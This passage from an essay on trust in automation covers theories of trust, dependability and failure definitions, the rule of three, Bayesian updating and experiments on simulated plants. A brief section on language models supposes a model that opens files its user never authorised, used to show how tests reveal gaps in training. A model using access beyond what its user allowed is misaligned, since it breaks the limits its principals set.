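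Nguyen also separates trust from non-trust, a neutral state in which a person isn't asking questions but would start as soon as something came up. This makes Martin harder to classify than he first appears. Suppose the number on the screen freezes for a minute. If Martin gets up to look at the basin, he was in the neutral state all along. If he tells himself that the screen does that sometimes, he has the resistance that Nguyen's definition requires. Robert Hoffman and colleagues list several kinds of trust in automation, including default trust, a name that would fit Martin in either case.

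In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe a basic trust in one's senses, in objects and in one's surroundings. This trust comes before any justified belief, because people need it to reason and inquire at all. When Ruth reads the gauge on the basin wall, she has to trust her eyes. Such trust is much like the persistence of the natural order in Muir's table. Needing this basic trust does not excuse Martin's attitude, though, since Ruth can investigate the controller without first taking it for granted.

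### A climber and a rope

Nguyen's example of a climber and her rope is useful for comparing these theories. The rope runs from the climber, through anchors on the rock, to a partner below who holds it if she falls. A novice has learned that modern ropes do not break in normal use, and she has chosen a partner she has good reason to think competent, but halfway up she still starts to worry. To remedy this, Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has her climb a little above her last anchor and jump off repeatedly until it bores her, then do the same from higher up. An experienced climber does not think about the rope and concentrates on the climb.

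The theories disagree about whether the novice or the experienced climber trusts the rope. The novice expects it to hold, knows it might not, and climbs anyway. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman count this as trust, and so does Luhmann. Nguyen says the novice is relying on the rope but does not fully trust it yet. He reserves full trust for the experienced climber, whose attitude looks more like what Luhmann calls confidence. Lee and See's definition covers both climbers, just as it covers both operators.

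Some philosophers would say that neither climber trusts the rope. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents. The argument concerns what people may reasonably feel when something fails them. Following Annette Baier, Nguyen gives the example of a colleague who walks past his door every day at five to twelve. If Nguyen uses this as his signal to go and teach, and one day the colleague doesn't come, Nguyen has no complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock, Nguyen could feel betrayed. On this view, the experienced climber merely relies on her rope, however calmly, because the rope has promised her nothing.

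But both climbers rely on their ropes equally, since either would be badly hurt if her rope broke. Reliance alone cannot explain the difference between them, and a philosopher who reserves the word "trust" for people will need another word for what Ilgner's pupil acquires. Nguyen adds that people do speak of being betrayed by things, as earthquake survivors do of the ground, which they have to keep relying on. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, likewise argues that people really do trust inanimate objects. How people talk cannot settle what trust is, and some of this talk may be metaphor, but the two climbers would still differ even if all of it were.

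Nguyen considers the view that a climber who trusts a rope is really trusting the people who made it. Nguyen attributes a view of this kind to Sanford Goldberg, who thinks that someone let down by a product is holding its designers to account. The same reply was used to defend the role of motives in Muir's theory. Nguyen answers that a climber may have complete faith in the manufacturer and still not know whether to use an old rope, because that depends on how the rope has held up over years of falls and rubbing on rock. The same is true of a pump that has run for ten years.

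A simpler account of the experienced climber is that she concluded long ago that her rope was safe, because it had held many times, and now acts on that conclusion without repeating the reasoning. People often do this. Somebody who decides in the morning to cook a stir-fry buys the vegetables in the evening without deciding again, and few people could list their evidence for most of what they remember. If this is all that happens, trust as assumption is just trust as judgement without the reasons in mind, and the theory does not need to treat it as a separate attitude.

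This fits many experienced operators, and may one day fit Ruth, but it does not fit Nguyen's toddler, who eats whatever his father hands him and has never judged his father to be reliable. It also does not fit the novice on the rock, who has correctly judged her rope to be reliable but still cannot stop questioning it. If a person can have either the judgement or the attitude without the other, they are not the same thing, even though one often leads to the other. Nguyen gives a related warning against confusing what trust is with the basis on which someone came to trust.

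An evaluative theorist could object that the novice's problem is fear, which can persist even when a person trusts completely. The novice might be just as nervous on a glass floor she knows to be safe. This objection is fair, but it does not apply to the toddler or Martin, because neither has formed a judgement that fear could interfere with.

Whatever we call Martin's attitude, it matters in practice whether it rests on a judgement. The experienced climber can say when she last examined her rope and what she found, so when it takes a bad fall over a sharp edge, she knows which part of her reasoning no longer holds. Somebody who borrowed the rope and never thought about it has no such reasoning to revise. The borrower can still form a judgement by finding out which falls the makers designed the rope to hold and what has happened to it since. She can do this and still climb without worrying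 about the rope, because Nguyen's account allows people to question a thing beforehand and stop once they depend on it.

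## What a specification and a record of past operation can establish

An operator has two kinds of evidence about a machine, its specification and its record of past operation. Martin relies on the specification without examining it, while Ruth relies mostly on the record. How much either kind of evidence can establish depends on what counts as a failure and how often the machine has had the chance to fail.

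### What counts as a failure

In work on dependable computer systems, Avizienis and colleagues define a system's function as what people intend it to do. The functional specification describes that function, and the service is what users see the system doing. A failure occurs when the service stops carrying out the function, even if it still follows the specification. A specification that describes the function badly contains a specification fault, which can come from a misinterpretation, an unwarranted assumption, an inconsistency or a typing mistake. Users may discover the fault only from its consequences, so people can disagree about whether a failure has happened.

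Avizienis and colleagues also distinguish a failure from the fault and error that precede it. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a failure follows only if the error affects the service. Suppose a contact in the pump station's level sensor has corroded. In dry weather this fault does no harm and is called dormant. One damp night the contact sticks, and the controller stores an erroneous level of 1.2 metres when the water is at 1.9. If the rain stops, no failure follows, but if it continues, the pump runs too slowly and the road floods. The screen gives no warning because it uses the same sensor and shows 1.2 metres throughout, though Ruth might notice the problem from the gauge on the basin wall. A system with a long record free of failures may still contain any number of dormant faults like this one.

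Avizienis and colleagues originally define dependability as the ability to deliver a service "that can justifiably be trusted". Since every system fails sometimes, they add another definition that supplies a test, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They define trust as accepted dependence. Accepting dependence involves judging it tolerable, but this judgement can be implicit, unthinking or, if there is no alternative, unwilling. Ruth and Martin therefore both trust the controller in this sense. Avizienis and colleagues also suggest measuring trust by how far one party makes no provision for the other's failures. By this measure, staff who keep a spare diesel pump on a trailer trust their station's controller less than staff at a station without one, regardless of how much trust either group reports.

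### Meeting the specification and doing what is needed

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that a component that meets its requirements has not failed, even if the result is a disaster. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Reliability is the probability that a component will meet its requirements over a given period and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can therefore produce its chemicals reliably while poisoning the neighbourhood.

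Whether a controller failed during a flood can depend on which definition is used. If 500 litres a second flow into the basin and the road floods, Leveson would say that a controller specified for up to 400 has not failed. Avizienis and colleagues could say that it has, because people intended it to keep the road dry and the specification did not provide for that much water. Either definition is workable, but an engineer's report of "no failure" after a flood may be true only under Leveson's.

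A system can thus meet or miss its specification, and it can do or not do what the situation needs. The pump controller could end up in any of the four combinations:

| | The controller does what the night needs | The controller does not do what the night needs |
|---|---|---|
| It meets its specification | 300 litres a second flow in, and the water stays below two metres | 500 litres a second flow in, the pump runs at full speed as specified, and the road floods |
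| It misses its specification | The pump should stop when its motor overheats, but a broken heat sensor lets it run on through a storm, and the road stays dry | 300 litres a second flow in, the controller misreads the level, and the road floods |

Leveson's best-known example of a system that failed despite meeting its requirements is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced stray signals as they unfolded, which was normal. Its software followed the engineers' requirements in treating these signals as a landing, so it shut the engines down too early. A textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, similarly attributes an aircraft accident at Warsaw to software that followed an incomplete specification.

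Leveson's examples of the opposite case, in which missing the specification turns out well, are human operators who prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was unsafe in the circumstances. She notes that others praise operators when this works and punish them for being unreliable when it does not. When a system misses its specification and harm follows, it has failed under both definitions. Before the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, for example, nobody had inserted the safety disk that should have backed up the valves while a worker washed the pipes.

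Ruth knows whether the road stayed dry each night, so her record sorts nights by the columns of the table, but not by the rows. On one of her four good nights, the heat sensor might have been broken and the road stayed dry anyway. Martin's assumption concerns only the row.

Testing before delivery has the same limit as Martin's assumption. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson argues that tests can show whether software is consistent with its requirements, but not whether the requirements are flawed. Even consistency is hard to establish, since an aircraft collision-avoidance system has, by one estimate, 10^40 possible states, far more than anyone could test. Leveson also says that in the hundreds of accidents involving software that she has seen, programmers had never wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This evidence is weaker than it sounds,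 because her cases leave out the programming errors that testers caught before they could do harm, and because after almost any accident an investigator can find something that the requirements should have mentioned. But it does suggest that an operator checking a specification should spend more time on what it omits than on whether the machine meets it.

### How much a clean record supports

Experience can reveal what a specification left out, provided there is enough of it. Suppose that a system has the same probability of failing, p, each time somebody uses it, and that no use affects the next. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians look for the value of p that would give such a clean record only one time in twenty:

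(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. This is a 95 per cent upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in twenty.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication, as long as they had operated on more than 30 patients. A special rule is necessary because the standard formula for confidence bounds fails when nothing has gone wrong yet, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. The formula uses the observed failure rate, so a rate of zero would make the upper bound zero as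 well. For short records, the exact calculation gives a lower figure than 3/n, and the table uses the exact figure where the difference matters.

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 |

By this formula, Ruth's four heavy rainfalls are compatible with a controller that fails in half of all heavy rainfalls. The formula counts only outcomes, but Ruth has better reasons for her opinion. She knows how the controller works, and she remembers that the pump had speed in reserve on the worst of the four nights. Outcomes alone would take too long to persuade her. At four heavy rainfalls in seven months, 1,000 of them would take about 146 years, and the 30,000 that support a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take more than 4,000 years.

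Designers of aircraft electronics aim for a much lower failure rate still. *Dependability foundations*, a set of university lecture slides, gives their target as 10^-9. If that is a rate per hour of flight, as is usual, demonstrating it by the rule of three would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

The bound is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the record, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes the estimate more pessimistic. If the sensor, the controller and the motor have all worked on the same 1,000 nights, adding their three bounds gives 0.009 for the station, although the same record supports a bound of 0.003 for the station as a whole.

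In other ways the rule of three overstates reliability. It is valid only if the uses are independent, but 200 changes of pump speed in one storm are hardly 200 independent trials, because they share the same sensor, leaves and weather. The next use must also be like the earlier ones. Leveson gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

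The American Patriot missile system had a similarly misleading record. According to Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in the Iraq war of 2003. It also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people, and Razin and Alexander think confidence from its earlier successes contributed. Nine successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a failure rate of 28 per cent would still be plausible. More importantly, intercepting missiles did not show how often the system would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions in that war, many with features that had not appeared in the Army's tests.

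### Borrowing other people's evidence

An operator who needs to know about rare failures has to rely on evidence that other people collected. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) uses two definitions from NASA's engineering handbook that describe this evidence. Qualification is testing to ensure that a design will meet its requirements in the conditions engineers anticipate, including some tests at the extremes of those conditions. Certification is an audit in which the responsible authority receives the results as grounds for approving the design. Engineers do each of these once per design, regardless of how many units the factory builds.

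Ruth could therefore learn from a certificate that the makers had run a pump of this type at 400 litres a second, but not what ten years of grit have done to the pump in her basin. For that she has only her own observations and the maintenance crew's inspections, so she needs both the certificate and this record.

*A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the US research organisation MITRE, explains that airlines gain permission to fly twin-engined airliners further from the nearest suitable airport as confidence in their engines grows. MITRE proposes introducing autonomous machines in the same way, limiting at first what a machine may do, so that its failures cause little harm, and relaxing the limits later. Many aircraft share a type of engine, so their hours add up much faster than one crew's would. The owner of the pump station could similarly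 pool records from every station with the same controller, and begin by leaving the station unattended only in light rain. The pooled nights would count towards the bound only if the other basins were reasonably like this one.

Expert evidence also has weaknesses. Leveson reports in Communications of the ACM that nearly every system whose accident she has examined came with a probabilistic risk assessment showing that the accident would not happen. Such an assessment combines the failure rates of the parts into a rate for the whole. Her cases all ended in accidents, so they cannot establish how often these assessments are right. Her stronger objection is that most assessments cover random hardware failures and treat them as independent. An analyst who combines the rates for the motor, the sensor and the switch therefore cannot account for a burst water main that the specification omitted.

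Some causes of accidents lie outside the equipment. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of another of Leveson's papers, reports that she compared five accidents from 1996 to 2000 and found that they shared problems in management and attitudes to safety, as well as technical problems. An operator would have trouble learning about any of these problems from a certificate.

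As with the makers' test figures, relying on a certificate counts as judging the pump reliable only if Ruth asks who tested it, at what inflow and how long ago.

### How far one failure should lower trust

Suppose the water rises above two metres on a night when only 300 litres a second flow in, well within the design conditions. How much less an operator should trust the controller afterwards depends on what she believed before, as some invented numbers show.

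Give Ruth a far longer record than she has, with 1,000 rainy nights and no failures. Suppose also that at the start she considered every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then makes her estimate of the failure rate

(failures + 1) / (uses + 2)

After 1,000 nights without a failure, her estimate of the chance of failure is 1/1,002, or about 0.001. If the controller fails on the next night, the estimate doubles to 2/1,003, or about 0.002, but she still expects the controller to work on 998 nights in 1,000. She has actually seen only four rainfalls, so a failure in the fifth would raise her estimate from 17 per cent to 29 per cent and give her good reason to watch the sixth closely.

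Now take a man who thinks only about whether the controller conforms to its specification. He is 99 per cent sure that it does, and in that case he expects it to fail once in a million uses. If it does not conform, perhaps because somebody wired it wrongly, he expects it to fail once in a hundred. It fails on the first night that he uses it. The two possible explanations compare as follows:

- It conforms and failed anyway: 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 1 in 1,000,000.
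- It does not conform and failed: 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Non-conformity is about a hundred times more probable as an explanation, so his confidence that the controller conforms should fall from 99 per cent to about 1 per cent. The large drop is justified because he allowed for only two kinds of controller, an excellent one and a poor one, and an excellent one almost never fails on its first night.

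When the failure occurs matters as much as how he divides the possibilities. If the same man had first seen 1,000 nights without a failure, one failure would leave him about 99.6 per cent sure that the controller conforms. A controller that fails once in a hundred uses has only about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 nights without failing, so he would already have nearly ruled out that possibility. Experience can also make a belief about a specification harder to overturn, provided the person takes that experience into account.

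Neither calculation describes Martin exactly, because both are for a person who weighs evidence, and he has never put a probability on anything. Taking for granted that a system performs as designed is closest to being 100 per cent sure that it does, and Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 100 per cent. Someone that certain would blame the sensor and carry on, whereas if Martin were 99 per cent sure, his trust could collapse overnight. Experiments have measured drops in trust after failures, and only such evidence can show which pattern real operators follow.

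The calculations would also change if the inflow that night had been 500 litres a second. A conforming controller and a badly wired one would both have let the road flood, so the flood would be almost no evidence about which one the station has. The man who was 99 per cent sure should stay about 99 per cent sure. Ruth should expect more trouble in storms of that size, but her expectations of the controller in ordinary rain should stay much the same. Both need to know the inflow to make this correction.

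### Systems that learn from data

All of this assumes that an engineer wrote the controller's rules. Engineers can also train a controller by giving a program ten years of readings from the basin and letting it adjust itself until the pump speeds it chooses would have kept the water down. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and the makers may be unable to state it. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how machines can give their users grounds for trust, notes that people expect such systems to work regularly on data they have not processed before, and that even the designers can find them hard to understand and predict.

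A trained controller can still have a specification. "Below two metres at up to 400 litres a second" specifies a result, so testers can check any controller against it. But Ruth could extend her trust in the old controller beyond her four rainfalls because she knew how it responded to rising water. If nobody can tell her how the trained one responds, she has less reason to expect it to respond to 390 litres a second much as it does to 350, and she has to rely more on the count of past nights, which is subject to the limits of the rule of three.

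The design conditions are also harder to write down for some of these machines. Hobbs and colleagues observe that autonomous systems in space have to act appropriately in a wide and often poorly defined range of circumstances. They also describe qualification as something engineers need to do only once, as long as the design does not change. But retraining a controller on another year of data changes how it behaves, perhaps in storms that nobody was thinking about. Razin and Alexander argue that testers of artificial intelligence have to keep assessing it, because a single assessment goes out of date.

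For language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, even the required results are specified loosely. No document could list every conversation a model might have. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that specify how their models should behave, but these consist largely of principles, priorities and examples in ordinary prose. They resemble a professional code of conduct more than a numerical limit such as 400 litres a second.

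Testers can nevertheless check a model against such a document one clause at a time. They might take the clause that a model should admit when it does not know something, write 300 conversations in which it applies, and count the replies that break it. If they find none, they can estimate by the rule of three that the rate of breaches is below about 1 per cent for conversations like those 300. The model could still break the clause as many as 10,000 times in a million such conversations. Users will also raise subjects and try tricks that the testers did not think of.

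Breaches of a language model's specification are hard to count. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply was respectful, or whether it revealed too much, so disputes about whether a failure has occurred become routine. Such disputes would be only occasional at a pump station, where the water in the basin is either above two metres or below. Clauses can also conflict. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. The engineers can settle that conflict by listing the cases. Developers who ask a language model to be both frank and kind can rank the two or give examples, but they have to leave most cases to whatever the training produced.

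A conventional controller performs as designed if somebody worked out its behaviour and built a machine that behaves that way. For a trained system, the phrase means that training produced the behaviour the developers wanted, and the developers need tests to find out whether it did. For example, a developer might clearly require a model to work only on files its user has authorised, but find in tests that it sometimes opens others because training failed to instil the requirement.

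Users who trust a language model because its developers have published a specification are therefore assuming more than Martin does about his pump. Like him, they assume that the specification describes the right behaviour, but they also assume that training instilled it. Their own experience gives them some protection, but this may not last, because a developer can replace the model behind a familiar product with a newly trained one that they have never used.

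## Experiments on how experience changes trust

Experiments are needed to find out how far one failure actually lowers an operator's trust, since arithmetic can show only how far it should. Muir and Neville Moray ran two experiments on a simulated milk pasteurising plant, published as *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Other researchers have since used versions of the same plant.

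### The pasteurisation plant

Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant on a computer for her thesis. Milk flows into a main vat, and a pump moves it to a heater, where steam warms it. A three-way valve then directs the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The participant tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If the vat runs empty, the plant shuts down.

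The operator sets the temperature and flow of the steam by hand. She can switch the pump between two modes at any time. In manual mode, she types in the flow she wants, and in automatic mode, the controller matches the pump's flow to the rate at which milk enters the plant.

Two functions of the pump can go wrong, its control and its display, and each can be accurate, have a constant error or have a variable error. In Jieun Lee's version, a pump with a constant control error delivers 10 per cent more than the requested flow. With a variable control error, it delivers a random amount close to the request, usually within 2 per cent of it. A constant display error adds 10 per cent to the number on the screen, and a variable one makes the number jump about. Combining the three kinds of control with the three kinds of display gives nine versions of the plant. If someone asks for 20 litres a second,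 the accurate settings and the constant errors have these effects:

| Control | Display | Actual flow | Flow on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 20 | 20 |
| Accurate | 10% too high | 20 | 22 |
| 10% too high | Accurate | 22 | 22 |
| 10% too high | 10% too high | 22 | 24.2 |

A participant who asks for 20 litres and sees 22 on the screen can't tell whether the control or the display is wrong. To find out, she has to watch the main vat, which will drain too fast only if the pump is really moving 22 litres. Once she knows that the control has a constant error, she can correct for it by asking for about 18 litres to get 20, but she can't correct for a variable error this way.

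After each run, participants marked 100-millimetre lines to rate their overall trust in the pump, their trust in its control and in its display, and its competence and responsibility. They also rated the three components of trust that Muir had borrowed from research on couples: how far they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), how far they could count on it to do its job (dependability), and how far it would be able to cope with other states of the system in future (faith).

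### Competence and harmless errors

Muir and Moray recruited graduate students for both experiments. Those in the first had experience of process control or thermodynamics, and those in the second were engineers. Comparing the original work with her own, Jieun Lee describes its sample as six men who could earn a bonus and who trained for seven sessions and until they scored at least 80 per cent. They trusted the pump most when it was accurate, less when it had a constant error and least when it had a variable one, whether the error was in the control or the display.

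Trust in these experiments depended mainly on perceived competence. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. For example, in Jieun Lee's first replication, with 12 male students in Japan, overall trust averaged 83 out of 100 when the pump's display was accurate and 75 when it had a variable error, while the average score for pasteurising milk hardly differed, at 93.5 and 92.8 per cent. The constant control error lowered the score more, but participants' trust in the pump did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

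Lowering trust because of a harmless error can be sensible. A number that jumps about is a sign of a fault, which may later spoil milk even if it has spoiled none so far. Someone who judged the pump only by its output would miss this sign. But the participants in the replication reacted more to an error they could see than to one that made them lose milk, so their trust was a poor guide to how well the plant was working.

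In Jieun Lee's first replication, ratings of responsibility predicted overall trust better than ratings of competence in eight of the nine versions of the plant, so she did not confirm that competence matters most. But the two questions were very similar. For competence, participants judged whether the pump performed its function properly and delivered the requested flow. For responsibility, they judged whether it did the task it was designed to do and maintained the volume in the system. Participants who rated the pump highly on one usually did so on the other, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). In both the original and the replication, then, trust followed how well people thought the pump worked. Neither tested responsibility in Muir's fuller sense, in which a machine with power over people serves their interests.

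### How far distrust spreads

Muir and Moray found that when operators distrusted one function of a component, they also trusted its other function less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. For example, faults in the pump had no significant effect on trust in the three-way valve.

Jieun Lee's second replication, with 12 engineering students, half of them women, also found that distrust spread within the pump. Trust in the pump's control averaged 69 when the display had a variable error, compared with 81 when the display was accurate. The display doesn't affect what the pump does, but participants judge the control largely by the display. When the number on the screen is wrong, they often can't tell which of the two is at fault, so it is reasonable for them to doubt both until they find out. Her first replication found no significant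 spread of this kind.

John Lee and Moray used another version of the plant and also found that participants could lose trust in one part without losing it in the others. Later studies contradict this. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews experiments in which people monitored aircraft gauges with the help of several automatic aids. One faulty aid lowered trust in the reliable ones, although by less than it lowered trust in itself. Distrust still spread when researchers gave people feedback on each component separately and, in another study, when they used four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape.

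Lopez and colleagues then tried giving the components different voices. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through a voice assistant. At first the automation made no mistakes, but in the second half it was right only 60 per cent of the time in one room. Students with a single assistant for the whole house changed their trust in the automation of all four rooms. Those with a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice, lost trust only in the faulty room's automation. Both groups reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty room, so researchers could not have detected the difference in trust from usage alone.

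The experiments with the pasteurisation plant and the gauges may have given different results because a pump and a valve do different jobs, while several gauge monitors do the same job and look like copies of one product. A fault in one copy is some evidence about the others, since they may share a design or a supplier. If Ruth's controller misreads the water level because of a software error, she has good reason to doubt the same model at the next station, but much less reason to doubt the telephone.

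### Trust, self-confidence and manual control

In Muir and Moray's experiments, participants used the automation when they trusted it and controlled the plant by hand when they distrusted the automation. Trust and use were highly correlated. Participants also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

The link between trust and use was weaker in Jieun Lee's replications. In the first, the correlation between overall trust and time in automatic mode was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. In the second, it was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. These figures also combine many ratings from the same few people. Of the nine participants she analysed in the first replication, three always used automatic mode and three always used manual. A correlation across such a group can come from lasting differences between people, without anyone having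 switched to manual because their trust fell.

Self-confidence helps to explain why trust alone predicts use poorly. In 1994 John Lee and Moray reported that people tended to choose automatic control when they had little confidence in their ability to run the plant, and manual control when they had a lot. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation, describes four experiments with the plant that tracked trust, self-confidence and the choice of control. On this account, operators compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. If Ruth rates the pump controller at seven out of ten and herself at eight, she will probably run the pump by hand. A new colleague who also gives the controller seven, but gives himself four, will probably leave it on automatic.

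In Jieun Lee's second replication, whether participants trusted the pump more than their own ability to control it was only modestly related to their use of automatic mode. They spent 31 per cent of the time in automatic mode when they rated their trust higher and 25 per cent when they rated their confidence higher. The difference in manual adjustments to the pump was larger, at 19 and 45 respectively. Trust and self-confidence also rose together as people learned the task, which makes their effects harder to separate. After the first run with the automatic controller, ten of the 11 students Lee asked wanted to use it, mostly to get a good score with little trouble, but six of the 11 later ran the pump by hand during the experiment.

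### Faith, dependability and predictability

Muir had predicted that trust would depend first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. To test this, she and Moray looked at which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust at different points in a participant's experience. They found the reverse order. Faith that the pump would cope in future was the best predictor at first, followed later by dependability and then predictability.

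The reverse order makes sense if people have to use a machine before they have seen much of it, but a high rating for faith does not show why they trust it. A student who reasoned that a pump in a university experiment had probably been tested could have given the same rating as one who never considered that it could fail.

Jieun Lee's replications produced different results:

| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first replication | Lee, second replication |
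|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students | 12 engineering students, 6 of them women |
| Average score | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Time in automatic mode | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Best predictor of trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except at the end of training, when it was faith |

She suggests that people in the 1980s rarely encountered automation, while her own students had grown up with it and were more willing to depend on it. This may be part of the explanation, but the studies also differed in country, payment and some of the plant's settings. Her participants also found the faults hard to identify. In the first replication, nine of the 12 noticed that something was wrong but could not say whether the fault was in the control or the display.

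Dependability may have come first partly because of how the questions were worded. Asking how much someone can count on a pump to do its job is close to asking how much she trusts it, so the answers should match well whatever her trust is based on. Jieun Lee also ran a driving study in which dependability was usually the best predictor, but for that study the thesis prints the same question for dependability and faith, perhaps by mistake.

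The samples were also very small. With six people and three ratings that tend to rise and fall together, one unusual participant could change which rating comes first. Replications by other laboratories would help, but there seem to be few. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one, by Jieun Lee and her colleagues, and classes it as failed. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports another attempt to repeat the original experiment, but Jieun Lee co-wrote it, and her thesis draws partly on the same results. The evidence against the order that Muir and Moray found therefore comes largely from one group of researchers, and nobody has established a different order.

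### Trust after a fault

Muir and Moray report that trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions. John Lee and Moray designed their 1992 experiment differently, to see how trust responds to a single fault. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment. The plant now had two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could set to automatic or manual. They completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

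From these ratings, Lee and Moray built a time-series model, an equation that predicts trust after each trial from trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. With steady output and invented numbers, such a model might be

trust now = 3.2 + 0.6 × previous trust − 3 × fault

where "fault" is 1 if the pump failed in that trial and 0 if it did not. Someone whose trust has settled at 8 stays there as long as nothing goes wrong, because 3.2 + 0.6 × 8 = 8. A fault takes her down to 5. On the next three trials, all without faults, she climbs to 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4. Because each rating depends partly on the one before, one fault goes on affecting her trust for several trials after the pump has recovered.

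An equation of this form uses the previous rating to represent all of a person's past experience. An operator who reached a rating of 8 after four good nights and one who reached it after 1,000 would both fall to 5 after the same failure, although a single failure should matter much less to the operator with the longer record. The equation may describe three days in a laboratory well but be wrong about an operator with ten years of experience.

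Lee and Moray also found that trust could begin to recover while a fault continued. Jieun Lee links this to operators' understanding of a chronic fault and how to work around it. A participant who knows that a pump always delivers too much can ask for less and get what she needs. She then trusts the pump to keep delivering too much, a behavior that isn't in its specification and that she could only have learned by watching it.

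Jieun Lee had 56 drivers use a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself. On the third of four drives, the car handed control back to them with five seconds' warning. The cause was sudden fog for half of the drivers and a malfunction on a bend in clear weather for the other half. The malfunction gives a careful judge reason to doubt the car everywhere, but the fog is little reason to doubt it on a clear day, because the car was not designed to drive in such fog.

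The drivers' trust fell by an average of 3.6 points out of 100 both after the fog and after the malfunction. After a fourth drive without problems, it was at least as high as before the failure in both groups. The study is weak evidence that the drivers ignored the cause of the failure. The fall in trust was small and varied widely between drivers, so a real difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed. The fog was also a confusing case, because the same car had driven through fog without trouble on the first drive.

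### Rating every piece of advice

When a plant fails only twice in 60 trials, researchers have only two chances to see trust fall. Yang and colleagues created many more by replacing the plant with a memory test. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then gave them 40 trials, each pairing one of those pictures with a new one. In each trial, participants chose the picture they remembered, received a recommendation from an automated aid and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

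Trust rose when the aid was right and fell further when it was wrong. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would show some of this difference, which researchers often call a negativity bias. If an aid has been right 16 times out of 20 (80 per cent), one more success raises its success rate to 17 out of 21 (81 per cent), whereas one more failure lowers it to 16 out of 21 (76 per cent). The failure changes the rate four times as much as the success because failures are rarer. To show a bias with such an aid, researchers would have to find that failures changed trust more than four times as much as successes.

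Yang and colleagues found better evidence of bias in how people reacted to outcomes. When the aid was wrong, participants lost more trust if their own final answer was also wrong than if they had ignored the advice and answered correctly, even though the aid had performed equally badly in both cases. If operators do the same, Ruth would lose more trust in a slow controller on a night when the road flooded than on a night when the rain happened to stop in time, even if the controller had responded in the same way.

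Trust also depended on participants' own first answers. It rose more when the aid was right and the participant had been wrong, and there was weaker evidence that it fell more when the aid was wrong and the participant had been right. Yang and colleagues treat this as another bias, the contrast effect, in which people judge something by comparison with what is beside it. This is less clearly a mistake than blaming the aid for the outcome. Someone deciding whether to take advice needs to know whether the aid is right when she is wrong, since an aid that succeeds only on easy pictures does not help her.

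Yang and others also found that the average person's trust settles after repeated use of the same automation. They proposed a model in which trust follows a beta distribution, a family of curves that statisticians use to estimate a success rate from a count of successes and failures. As the count grows, each new result usually changes the estimate less. The model can therefore account for the length of a person's experience, which the simple equation above cannot.

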